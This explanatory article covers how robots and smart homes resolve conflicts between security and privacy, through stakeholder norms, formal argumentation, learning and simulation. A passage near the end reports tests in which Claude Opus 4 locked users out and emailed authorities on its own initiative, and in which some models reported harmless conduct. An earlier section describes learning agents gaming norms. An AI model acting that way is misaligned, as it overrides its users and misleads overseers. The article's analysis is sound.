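# How robots decide when human values conflict, with security against privacy as the main example

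## What it means for a robot's decision to fit human values

Robots in homes, care facilities, schools and public places sometimes have to act on what they sense about the people around them. Value alignment is the fit between what a robot does and the values of the people it serves or affects. This fit is hardest to achieve in ethically sensitive situations, where each action available to the robot supports one thing people value but undermines another. Security and privacy often conflict in this way, because a robot that protects people usually has to watch, record or report them.

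In a hypothetical case, a man has bought a robot to keep watch at night in his elderly mother's house. He lives in another city and has told the robot to report anything unusual to him. His mother has told it to stay out of her bedroom. At two in the morning, the robot hears her shouting behind her closed bedroom door, along with a man whose voice it doesn't recognize. A burglar may be attacking her, or she may be quarrelling about their father's will with her brother, who came to stay that afternoon. An attack and a quarrel would sound much the same from the corridor. The robot can go in, record the voices, call someone or leave.

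A stakeholder is anyone with a claim on how the robot acts. In this example, the stakeholders are the son who owns it, the mother who uses it, the firm that made it, the lawmakers who regulate it, and the brother. If the man in the room is the brother, he is also a bystander, a person the robot senses or affects who neither owns it nor agreed to its use.

### Values, norms and preferences

A value is something people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as privacy, safety or autonomy. A norm is a rule about how to act in a given situation, such as knocking before opening a bedroom door, and it often serves a value. A preference is what a particular person would choose from the available options.

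In the corridor, the mother's value, the norm of her house and her preference would each lead the robot to act differently. She values her safety, and at breakfast she would say that she wants help if someone attacks her. The norm in her house is that people knock and wait for an answer. At two in the morning, during a row about money, she would prefer everyone to go away. A robot acting on the value would check on her, one following the norm would knock and wait, and one acting on the preference would keep going. The preference is also poor evidence about the value, since a woman with an attacker standing over her may well call out that everything is fine.

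Designers cannot program a value directly. *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) observes that people may share values in the abstract but interpret them differently. It proposes that designers use the social norms of the setting to translate each value into formal requirements, and record which value each requirement came from. For example, privacy could become a rule about closed doors in one family and a rule about what the neighbours hear in another.

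There is some dispute about what a value is. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) consider the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of values as deeply held beliefs, tied to emotion, that guide people across many situations. They prefer the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to call something good is to claim that its other properties give us reasons to behave in certain ways towards it. On that view, a closed door matters because someone may be asleep, undressed or wanting to be alone, and those reasons can weaken when someone starts to scream.

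The same three researchers tried to list the values at stake when social robots work in healthcare, education and private homes. They narrowed 2,079 database records to 43 papers published up to 2023 and sorted 235 relevant passages from them into topics. They then revised the topics with the help of two focus groups of experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology, ending with 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Privacy has the most topics, with five: who gets access to the robot's data, whether bystanders consented, the robot's constant presence in intimate spaces, the profiling of users, and openness about what the robot can monitor.

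The list is of limited help in the corridor case. It uses "safety" to mean that the robot must not harm its user, and no topic covers a robot that protects its user from another person. The reviewers also excluded passages about moral dilemmas, so the list doesn't rank the values it names. Of the 43 papers, 24 dealt mainly with healthcare and only one with the home. The papers came from researchers working in North America and Western Europe, a bias the reviewers acknowledge.

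### Orders, interests, everyone's values, the law

Even when people agree on a list of values, a designer has to choose what the robot should align with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) considers six candidates: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her objective interests, and values.

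A robot could try to fit human values by following orders. The mother told the robot to stay out, so if it takes her literally, it leaves. Gabriel illustrates the danger of literal instructions with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The mother presumably meant that the robot should not wander in while she was dressing, and wasn't thinking of burglars. To follow her intention, the robot has to guess at an exception she never stated. Her son, meanwhile, ordered it to report. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2017) raises the general problem of whom a social robot works for, which may be the person in front of it, the relatives or medical provider who bought it, or the larger community.

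The robot could instead go by what the mother's behaviour reveals. Gabriel objects that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people face, and so very little about emergencies. The mother has shut her door on hundreds of nights, but nobody attacked her on any of them, so the shut door doesn't show what she would want during an attack. People also adapt to bad circumstances. A woman who had lived for years with a violent relative might have stopped expecting help, and a robot that learned from her behaviour would learn not to offer it.

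Her interests favour opening the door. Gabriel counts physical health and security among them, and a needless interruption would cause her some embarrassment, while an assault the robot missed could kill her. But a robot that reasons this way will come in every time she raises her voice. Gabriel also counts autonomy and social relationships among her interests, and a few months of these interruptions would harm both.

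The robot's decision also affects people other than the user. A recording would include the brother, who never agreed to anything. And the mother may be the one doing the hurting, in which case loyalty to the user means abandoning the victim. A robot that tried to serve the values of everyone affected would probably call a person who could come to the door, and keep no recording. The law limits the options too. Where it forbids recording a conversation without the speakers' consent, the robot may still be free to go in, call or leave. Dignum and colleagues insist that robots stay within the law, including the rules on user data. That narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because leaving could be lawful and still be a terrible thing to do.

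*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that much alignment research has imagined a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) instead describes a relation among four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society, any of whom can benefit in ways that harm another. For instance, the firm that made the robot might keep the recording to improve its product, against the mother's interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), which deals with AI assistants that people rely on over a long period, adds that even when a system's behaviour fits the user's interests at a given moment, the developer's choices may not fit what it owes the user. The robot could do nothing wrong all night, and the firm could still change what it does with stored sound the next month.

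Gabriel favours values as the target, partly because principles let a designer combine a person's directions with fixed limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they wish unless it harms someone else. In the corridor, the robot would obey the mother unless someone was coming to harm. This rule sounds right but is little help, because the robot does not know whether anyone is coming to harm and would have to intrude to find out, by opening the door or listening harder.

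Broad agreement on principles does not resolve conflicts between them either. Gabriel cites an analysis of 84 ethics documents by Jobin and colleagues that found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm), responsibility and privacy. Non-maleficence and privacy are both on the list, but agreement on the list does not settle which should take priority when they conflict. Human rights have wide support across cultures, but mostly as duties not to harm people. There is less support for duties to provide for people or come to their aid, and the robot would need a duty to aid as its reason for going through the door. Gabriel concludes that reasonable people will continue to disagree about morality, so designers should look for a fair way to choose principles rather than pick one moral theory and impose it on everyone who rejects it.

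### Deciding in advance or on the night

Once someone has chosen a target, the designers can make the decision in advance or the robot can make it during operation. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Moor, 2009) gives the standard vocabulary for this. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, designers make a cash machine check the balance and limit daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, apply general principles to it, and work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do the same and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

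One manufacturer could delete bedrooms from its robot's map, while another could make its robot call the emergency services whenever a sound exceeds a set volume. Both robots would be implicit ethical agents, but they would do opposite things that night because their design teams had answered the question differently months earlier, without hearing the shouting. An explicit agent would have principles such as "respect a closed door" and "help people in danger", estimate the likelihood of danger from the voices, and choose. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A robot whose volume threshold goes up when the family has guests would fall somewhere between the two.

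Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. This may not matter much for blame. Dignum and colleagues hold that robots are artefacts, which bear no moral or legal responsibility however well they reason, so responsibility falls on people and companies whether or not the robots count as agents.

Moor suggests testing how good an explicit agent is by comparing its decisions with human ones or by asking it for its reasons. He thinks the second test is more credible because people disagree about ethics so often. He also distinguishes a robot's competence to make a decision from its permission to make it. A robot might be able to choose a woman's next meal well, but she would still be right to want to choose it herself. Likewise, the mother could accept that the robot is good at judging shouting and still not want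 it to judge her own.

Designers can write a robot's principles down as rules, which is called the top-down approach. A famous fictional example is Isaac Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Moor points out that a robot that followed this law strictly would interfere constantly, because most human plans contain some risk. Programmers of real robots tend to be more modest, and according to Dignum and colleagues they often just put the robot's plans in a fixed order in a file. That works for a machine with one narrow task, but it works badly for a companion robot, which has to respect an old person's privacy and freedom of choice while also carrying out the doctor's care plan.

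The alternative is to have the robot learn from people, either by imitating someone who behaves well or by inferring what people care about from records of what they do, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Gabriel replies that this still leaves a moral question, because someone has to decide who counts as the moral expert and whose behaviour goes into the data. People also do not always act as they should, so no amount of data about their behaviour is enough by itself to show what they ought to do.

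Designs that combine rules and learning put fixed limits around learned behaviour, or start with rules and let the robot adapt them to the household. Gabriel mentions a proposed "ethical governor", a component that checks a system's outputs against moral constraints. His reservation about constrained optimisation, the most promising technique of this kind, is that designers must specify the constraints completely in advance, and that the system then tends to respect them only approximately.

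Dignum and colleagues also describe two ways to take the decision away from the robot. One is to arrange the environment so that the dilemma never arises, which in this house could mean a bedroom door that the robot cannot open. The other is to involve a human, but that person needs enough information to decide well. If the robot calls the son and he asks what is going on, it has to tell him something about his mother's bedroom, so she loses some privacy whatever he decides.

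### Kinds of security and kinds of privacy

"Security" and "privacy" each have several meanings. Physical security is the protection of people and property from attack, theft or intrusion. Public security is the protection of the general population, usually by the police. Information security is the protection of data and devices from unauthorised access. From here on, "security" alone means physical security.

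Information security usually supports privacy. Someone who hacks a robot in an old woman's house could watch her through its camera. The privacy page of the HRI Value Compass, a web tool that Abbo and colleagues built from their review, reports this worry from schools, where a hacked robot could be used for surveillance regardless of what anyone had consented to. But a secure connection does not guarantee privacy. The robot could send an encrypted recording of the woman to her son, and she may not want him to hear it.

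Physical security is the kind of security that may conflict with privacy, since a robot can hardly protect the mother without finding out what is happening to her. Whether the two really trade off is disputed, and courts approach such conflicts through the proportionality test. How much privacy she loses depends on what counts as privacy.

Privacy is, on one familiar account, control over information about oneself, so sending the recording is wrong because she did not agree to it. Another account treats privacy as seclusion. *Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots* argues that robot ethicists have concentrated on harms involving information and overlooked the need to withdraw from social contact now and then. On this account, even if the robot had stored and sent nothing, it would still have intruded on her privacy by coming into her room.

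The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum rejects definitions of privacy as secrecy or as control. In her account, contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which it was given. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, holds that judging a flow requires specifying five parameters. The last, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information passes. If the robot sends the son a recording, the five parameters are as follows.

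| Parameter | In this case | A change that could alter the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom it is about) | The mother and her brother | The mother and a burglar |
| Sender | The robot | The mother, who rings her son herself |
| Recipient | The son | A paramedic, or the manufacturer |
| Information type | The words of the quarrel | "Raised voices, 2 a.m." and nothing more |
| Transmission principle | Without the speakers' knowledge | At the mother's request |

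Consent is only one of many transmission principles (the conditions under which information is passed on), and the right one may not require the agreement of the person the information is about. Nissenbaum gives the example of doctors passing health information to public health officials to stop a disease from spreading.

An information flow that breaks an established norm initially counts as a violation, but closer examination can favor the new flow over the norm. Nissenbaum compares the old and new practices by the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She illustrates the last with medicine, where patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medical care. Similarly, if the mother learns that every raised voice reaches her son, she may unplug the robot at bedtime,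 leaving it unable to protect anyone.

The theory is not easy to apply to a robot listening from a corridor at night. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places, so knowing that a sound comes from a bedroom does not settle which norms apply. A family quarrel and a medical emergency can happen in the same bedroom, with different norms about who may know, and the robot has to work out which it is hearing before it can decide what it may pass on. What she calls data primitives, such as raw signals from a motion detector, pose another difficulty. They seem to have no meaning, so no privacy norm covers them, yet software can infer meaningful things from them. A volume reading taken outside a door is plausibly a data primitive until the software labels it "shouting". Nissenbaum also grants the critic's point that established norms may be the ones that suit the powerful, but she hopes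 the comparison will expose such cases.

### What a robot adds to a camera

A fixed camera in the corridor would raise some of the same questions. Nissenbaum notes that even in a public place, a camera removes reciprocity because people can no longer see who is looking at them. But the camera stays in one place, so the mother could learn what it covers and keep out of view. In *Robot-Sized Gaps in Surveillance Law*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2015) writes that robots differ from earlier devices because they actively explore the physical world. In another chapter, Calo sorts robots' effects on privacy into direct surveillance, increased access and social meaning. The robot in this house increases access because it can enter any room whose door is open.

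Robots have social meaning because people respond to humanlike machines as though someone were present. In a summary of his work published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Calo mentions reports of soldiers who risked their lives to save a robot under fire, and he concludes that a robot can interrupt solitude just as a person can. Arnold and Scheutz also cite preliminary experiments in which people found robots more persuasive and engaging when physically present than on a screen. One expert whom Abbo and colleagues consulted compared a robot's constant presence to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether the guard is watching. Like those inmates, people may change how they behave around a robot even while it monitors nothing.

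The robot can also intervene by knocking, going in or fetching someone. A wall camera could at most have recorded the shouting, so nobody would have asked why it didn't intervene. If the robot continues down the corridor and the man in the room was a burglar, the son will want to know who decided that it should keep going.

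## A smart home that finds a teenager smoking cannabis

Several people could share the decision. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposed software that takes norms from the owner, the manufacturer and the law, and works out an agreement among them whenever a hard case comes up. The name comes from the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. No police officer or company lawyer can be on call for every appliance, so each stakeholder has an "avatar" in the machine, a program that holds their norms and builds arguments from them.

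The example is a family house with cameras inside and an air-conditioning system that checks the air for dangers such as carbon monoxide. The house detects cannabis smoke in a teenager's room, looks up the local law, and finds that possession is illegal. It must then choose between doing nothing, alerting the adults, and alerting both the adults and the police. The family accepted the air sensors for safety, but the same sensors have now produced evidence of a crime.

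### The norms of the family, the manufacturer and the law

Liao and colleagues give each norm a label for the value it serves.

| Stakeholder | Norm | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | If a child smokes cannabis, that counts as bad behaviour | Health |
| Parents | If a child behaves badly, alert the parents | Responsibility |
| Parents | Once the parents know, do not alert the police | Autonomy |
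| Child | If the smoking is medical, it does not follow that it is illegal | (none given) |
| Manufacturer | Do good to our consumers | Good to consumers |
| Manufacturer | Obey the law | Legality |
| Manufacturer | Do not report consumers to the police unless the law requires it | Privacy |
| Law | If a minor smokes cannabis, that counts as illegal behaviour | Health, legality |
| Law | If someone behaves illegally, alert the police | Legality |

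The child's argument is a legal defence, which is irrelevant to whether the parents should know. Adolescents have their own views about robots that report to their parents, but no norm in this example protects the teenager's privacy from the adults in the house. The word "privacy" appears only once, as the manufacturer's reason for keeping the police away from its customers. No stakeholder has a norm that supports doing nothing, although that was one of the three options.

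The last norm in the table is stricter than many real legal systems, which do not require people to report a minor drug offence they happen to discover. Without this norm, there would be no argument for calling the police.

### Which arguments can stand together

Liao and colleagues handle the clash with formal argumentation, a branch of logic for reasoning when people disagree. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so if the house's reasoning included both "alert the police" and "do not alert the police", any conclusion would follow. Formal argumentation keeps both claims and identifies which arguments someone could accept together. In the abstract version, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, each argument is a point in a diagram and each attack is an arrow from one point to another.

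The house can build five arguments:

- **A (parents):** Do not alert the police. Smoking cannabis is bad behaviour, the parents should hear about bad behaviour, and once they have heard, the police should stay out of it.
- **B (law):** Alert the police. A minor who smokes cannabis is breaking the law, and the police should hear about that.
- **C (manufacturer):** Do not alert the police. The firm should do good to its consumers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it.
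- **D (child):** If the smoking is medical, nobody can infer that it is illegal.
- **E (the house's observations):** The smoking is recreational.

A and B attack each other because their conclusions contradict, and so do B and C. D attacks B's step from "smoking" to "illegal" without contradicting B's conclusion or the claim that the child is smoking. E attacks D by contradicting its claim that the smoking is medical, and nothing attacks E.

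A set of arguments is conflict-free if none of its members attacks another. It defends its members if, whenever an outside argument attacks one of them, some member attacks that argument. A preferred extension is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and is not contained in any larger set with both properties. It represents a position that someone could hold consistently against every objection in the diagram.

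Nothing attacks E, so every preferred extension contains E and excludes D. If the house accepts B, it must reject A and C. B attacks both of them in return, and E attacks D, so the set {B, E} defends itself. No other argument can be added to it, and the house alerts the police. If the house accepts A instead, it must reject B. The set {A, E} already defends itself, but C can be added without conflict, so the preferred extension is {A, C, E}. In this case the house tells the parents and does not alert the police.

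If the smoking were medical, E would disappear. D would then be unopposed and defeat B, leaving {A, C, D} as the only preferred extension, and the house would tell the parents without anyone having to weigh legality against privacy. An air sensor can't tell whether cannabis was prescribed, but the example assumes an observation that rules out medical use.

C is also weaker than it looks in the diagram. The manufacturer promises not to report people "unless it is legally required", and the law in this example does require it. The manufacturer also has a norm about obeying the law, which none of the five arguments uses. Together, its norms seem to put it on the side of the police, which would leave only the parents arguing against the call. The diagram doesn't show this because it treats C as a single point.

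### How the ranking of values decides

The house needs a way to choose between the two preferred extensions, so Liao and colleagues collect the values behind each one. The extension that leads to the police call is supported by legality and health. The one that keeps the police out is supported by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and also health, because the parents object to the smoking on health grounds. The house then applies a ranking of the six values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health.

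A ranking of single values does not yet say which set of values is better, and the paper offers two principles for that:

- Under the **democratic principle**, the first set is at least as good as the second if, for every value in the second, the first contains a value that ranks at least as high.
- Under the **elitist principle**, the first set is at least as good as the second if the second contains some value that every value in the first matches or outranks.

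The democratic principle selects calling the police, because legality outranks every value on the other side. The elitist principle produces a tie. Both sets of values contain health, which ranks lowest, so every value in either set matches or outranks a value in the other.

If the top two values are swapped, responsibility comes first and legality second. Everyone's norms and the facts stay the same. Under the democratic principle, responsibility then outranks both legality and health, and nothing on the police side matches it, so the house tells the parents but not the police. The elitist principle still gives a tie because health is still at the bottom.

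The names of the principles are misleading. As long as no two values share a rank, the democratic principle compares only the highest value on each side, and the elitist principle compares only the lowest. Six values can be ranked in 720 orders. Under the democratic principle, the 120 orders with legality on top lead to the police call, the 120 with health on top give a tie, and the other 480 keep the police out. Under the elitist principle, 480 orders lead to the police call, 120 keep the police out, and 120 give a tie. More values support keeping the police out, so that side is more likely to have the highest value but also more likely to have the lowest. Choosing the principle therefore gives someone about as much power as writing the ranking, although it looks like a much more technical choice.

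Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to supply it when approving a product for sale, although users might be free to set the order for a system that can do little damage. They contrast a smart home with an aircraft autopilot and note that a malfunctioning house can't kill hundreds of people. By that reasoning, the family could set the ranking for this house. Few parents would put legality first, though a government might well do so, and the teenager would have no say in either case.

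Liao and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest another layer of argument to settle the ranking, though that layer could also end in a tie. They also worry that the order of submission could be unfair. If the manufacturer and the lawmaker have to submit their norms first, a user who has read them can write norms designed to win.

The design does make the decision easy to trace. If the parents ask why the police are at the door, the house can list the norms it used, show which arguments it rejected and which argument defeated each one, and point to the ranking. The parents would learn that their argument lost because legality ranked above responsibility, but not why it was ranked that way.

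### Letting one stakeholder prevail only as a last resort

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents the successor to this design, which drops the fixed ranking and sets no overall order of stakeholders or values, because people may not agree on one. The paper compares the stakeholders to sovereign countries, none of which stands above the others in international law. The new component can turn a machine into an implicit ethical agent, in Moor's terms, or advise an explicit one, depending on how engineers connect it.

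The machine first checks whether any stakeholder regards the situation as ethically sensitive. If none does, it carries on as normal. If the situation is sensitive but everyone's norms support the same action, it takes that action. For example, when a smart hospital detects ordinary smoke, every stakeholder wants the fire alarm to sound. The machine goes through three further steps only if the norms diverge, and it can stop as soon as one of them removes the conflict.

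The running example is a smart speaker that stores what it hears and has picked up signs of an event that could kill many people. The user wants devices to protect privacy but also to report grave dangers to the authorities. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission in such a case. The device must obey the law, and firms doing business in Norway must follow the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.

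The speaker first compares everyone's arguments in a single diagram. This leaves two positions: collect data without permission and report the threat, or protect the users' privacy.

Next it pools the norms, so that one stakeholder's norm can supply a premise for another's. Under a norm from the manufacturer, being a registered company in Norway counts as doing business there. Under a legal norm, such businesses must follow the GDPR. The manufacturer's norm supplies the premise that the legal norm needs, which produces a new argument that the speaker should comply with the GDPR. Here the new argument makes the conflict worse, leaving the speaker with three incompatible positions. Pooling works better in a variant where the law permits the firm to set privacy aside. That permission overrides the duty to protect privacy, so the speaker obeys the law and reports the threat.

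The machine lets one stakeholder prevail only if pooling fails. The law then prevails over the user if the speaker has found a critical danger, and otherwise the user prevails. In the example there is a danger, so the speaker obeys the law, complies with the GDPR, reports the threat and gives up on protecting privacy. In the cannabis house nobody's life is at stake, so the same rules would put the family above the law and keep the police out.

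This improves on a single ranking because a mass killing and a joint can lead to different decisions. But somebody has to write the rules about which stakeholder prevails, and Liao and colleagues again take those rules as given. They do block one obvious abuse, in which a stakeholder words its own norms to promote itself over the others.

The result also depends on a hand-written table of which conclusions clash. In that table, protecting privacy is incompatible with obeying the law but compatible with complying with the GDPR. This is an odd way to treat a data protection regulation, and it helps produce a speaker that complies with the GDPR but does not protect its users' privacy. Another engineer could have filled in the table differently and got a different recommendation. Liao and colleagues say they aim to give stakeholders a place to state and discuss such rules, not to solve the speaker's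 dilemma.

### Training a machine to follow the argument

Both versions pick an action in advance from rules that people wrote. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, lists the drawbacks of this approach. Building and evaluating the diagrams takes a lot of computation. The machine cannot handle uncertainty and does not adapt to the consequences of its actions. The avatars also put their owners' confidential information at risk. A manufacturer might have to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other firms. Rivals could use this information against the manufacturer, which therefore has a reason to tell its avatar as little as possible.

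Alcaraz combines Jiminy with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that follows each action. In his system, π-NoCCHIO, the stakeholders' avatars check each action against the norms, one by one, after the program has taken it. If the program has broken a norm, the avatars argue about whether the circumstances created an exception. Unless they establish one, the program receives a penalty of minus one.

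One of his examples is a norm against stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues for an exception because taxis have to pick people up, but withdraws it for off-duty taxis. The police avatar cancels the exception on a high-speed road or when a parking space is nearby.

The program keeps separate running estimates of the expected reward and the expected violations for each action. It first discards the actions that involve too many violations, then takes the most rewarding of the rest. Alcaraz keeps the two estimates separate because, if violations were just deducted from the reward, a large enough reward would outweigh any violation.

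A human operator can also switch some norms on or off while the machine is running. In the cannabis house, the parents could disable the norm about calling the police. An intruder could do the same, so Alcaraz proposes making the most sensitive norms impossible to edit. The designer would have to decide which norms those are.

A program that loses points for breaking a norm may learn to game it, a problem Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. A house trained to alert the police unless the smoking is medical might learn to log every joint as medical. The thesis proposes some ways to limit this and tests them in small artificial environments. Alcaraz tested the main system on a simulated taxi, so we can infer little from the results about how it would treat a family. The two Jiminy papers contain only worked examples, and none of this has been tried in an actual household.

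### The same house under four moral theories

In all these designs, the stakeholders supply norms, and the machine does not examine the moral theory behind them. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, object that agreement among stakeholders is close to morality but not necessarily the same. They also think norms for specific situations scale badly, because every new situation needs more of them. They would rather load a person's whole ethical theory into the machine, in a file of a few kilobytes.

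Their format, Genet (short for General Ethical Theory), records whether the theory judges actions by their consequences, which beings count morally, and which principles apply. It also records the "agent", meaning the person, family or business on whose behalf the machine reasons. The choice of agent can matter more than the theory. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a smart home that detects violence between two parents. The house may call the police to stop the violence if the agent is the family, but if the agent is the abusive husband, it may protect him by not calling.

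They then take the cannabis case from the 2019 paper. The smoker is now the family's teenage daughter, the agent is the family as a whole, and the house has a further option, which is to speak only to her. They work out the answer under four theories:

| Theory | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (maximise everyone's satisfaction) | A police call harms the family through lost privacy and a fine or arrest, but it makes the public safer, and the public is larger | Tell the police |
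| Egoism (maximise the agent's satisfaction) | The parents can deter her without outside involvement, while a word to her alone would change little | Tell the parents |
| Christian divine command theory (follow the Ten Commandments) | The only relevant commandment forbids lying, and the family should not object to the police knowing | Tell the police |
| Kantianism (act only in ways everyone could, and never use people merely as means) | Nobody could want a world where people report crimes only when it suits them, and doing so treats the police as a mere means | Tell the police |

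The recommended action changes with the theory, as Rautenbach and Keet set out to show. However, three of the four theories recommend involving the police. The exception is egoism, which counts only the family's interests, so a family that could choose its theory from a menu could keep the police away by choosing egoism.

The individual verdicts are less certain than the table suggests. The files fix each theory's principles, but someone still has to work out what they imply in this case. Rautenbach and Keet did this themselves rather than having a program do it, and each step leaves room for another answer. The utilitarian argument compares the number of people on each side but not how much each of them gains or loses. An arrest could do the daughter lasting harm, while reporting one joint makes the average neighbour hardly any safer. The divine command file includes a principle of respect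 for parents, which might favour telling them first, but the argument doesn't mention it. A Kantian could reply that keeping quiet is not lying, and that everybody could follow a rule of leaving minor offences to parents.

Genet can discount what people ask for while they are drunk or high, and the sample file for this family sets a threshold for that. If the house applied the threshold, it might give the daughter's request no weight if she begged it not to tell anyone, because she had been smoking. Rautenbach and Keet don't apply the threshold in this case, but they do in another, where a carer robot disregards a drunk patient's order for more alcohol.

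### Should a machine report wrongdoing at all?

Reporting is easy to justify for the smart speaker, where silence could lead to many deaths, but whether the smart home should report the teenager depends on what one thinks of the leniency people show each other. On the Kantian argument in the table, selective reporting is unjust because it leaves some crimes unpunished merely for convenience. Liao and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in their 2023 article. They point out that legal systems assume everyone is human, and that this allows some flexibility, since nobody prosecutes every violation. A company could build a device that reported every offence its user committed, but they doubt anyone would buy such a "totalitarian 'surveillance' device".

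If that flexibility is part of how the law is meant to work, a machine that reports everything makes the law harsher without a vote by any legislature. If the flexibility exists only because the police don't know about offences, the machine corrects a flaw. The machine could also make mistakes. A neighbour who smells smoke can ask a question before calling anyone, but a house that mistakes incense for cannabis could send the police to a child's bedroom, and every house with the same software could make the same mistake.

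Large language models now face this choice without a ranking or a table of norms. Anthropic's system card for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, describes how they behaved in tests. In some staged scenarios, the users were doing something seriously wrong, and Opus 4 could run commands on a computer and had instructions to take initiative or act boldly. Under those conditions, it often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it found plans to falsify clinical trial data at a drug company and wrote to US regulators. Anthropic noted that Opus 4 took such actions more readily than earlier models, and warned that it could act mistakenly if someone gave it incomplete or misleading information.

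These tests show what a model can do when its instructions push it towards bold action, but they give little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. Later tests suggest that the worry about misfiring was justified. When Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing models, in October 2025, it reported that some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. The models seemed to respond to the outline of a story about corporate misconduct, largely regardless of whether anyone was being hurt. A smart home with the same weakness might react to the mere appearance of wrongdoing, such as smoke behind a teenager's closed door.

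In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. But it considers Claude's judgement not yet good enough and the stakes of mistakes too high, so it asks Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as ruled out for now. Here the manufacturer sets the priority, and as with the parents' choice in the 2019 example, the police are not told. This rule does not settle whether a Claude model running the house should tell the parents, who would be its users and not outsiders.

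## A robot that simulates the outcomes of its actions

The Jiminy designs reason from norms and do not predict what a call to the police would lead to. The roboticist Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, designed robots that simulate what would happen after each action open to them and choose by comparing the results, using a component he calls a consequence engine. *How ethical is your ethical robot*, his post on the robotics site Robohub, argues that building on consequences is practical because a simulator can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues.

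### From simulation to choice

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explain the engine with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine repeats the same cycle over and over:

1. A tracker supplies the current position and heading of the robot and the person.
2. The engine simulates one possible next action, including what the person would do in the meantime, and then does the same for every other action.
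3. An evaluator gives each outcome two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person. Safety scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.
4. A separate layer of logic compares the scores and passes its verdict to the robot's ordinary controller.

With four possible actions, the scores might look like this:

| Robot's action | Robot | Person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
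| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that puts her in the least danger. Here it drives into her, because every other action ends with her in the hole.

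The designer determines much of the robot's behavior in advance by choosing the scores. If a collision also scored 10 for the person, every action would look equally bad for her, and the robot would stay out of the way and let her fall.

### One person to save, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One robot, named A after Asimov, had the engine, and another, named H, stood in for a person. Their arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A received the hole's location as data, but H could not sense the hole. H drove straight ahead and swerved only when something got in its way.

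The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so every half-second the engine could simulate about 300 seconds, enough to look ten seconds ahead for about 30 actions. With so many options, the team replaced the simple table with a weighted sum. One term favoured moving A towards its destination, and a stronger one favoured moving it towards any robot in danger.

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. With H in the arena, A left its route in every run, cut in front of H so that H swerved away from the hole, and then continued to its destination. This was a success, but H was unusually easy to save. A's simulation assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line, which it nearly did, and H always turned aside when blocked. The team had also programmed the arena's layout into the simulation beforehand, so A could not have responded to a change in its surroundings.

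The team then added a second stand-in, H2. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole, facing it. The published paper reports that A rescued at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. Winfield writes in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that A rescued one in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14.

### Why the robot hesitated

A failed 14 times, although it had enough time to save one of the two stand-ins. In the videos, A would start towards one stand-in, detect the other almost at once and turn towards that one instead. While it turned back and forth, both fell into the hole.

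The engine's design probably explains why A did not settle on one stand-in. Every half-second the engine starts over from the current positions, and it keeps no record of which stand-in A was heading for. When two rescues have nearly the same score, a tiny movement can change which one ranks higher, and the next can change it back. When there is only one person to save, starting over helps because it corrects errors in the simulation as A gets closer.

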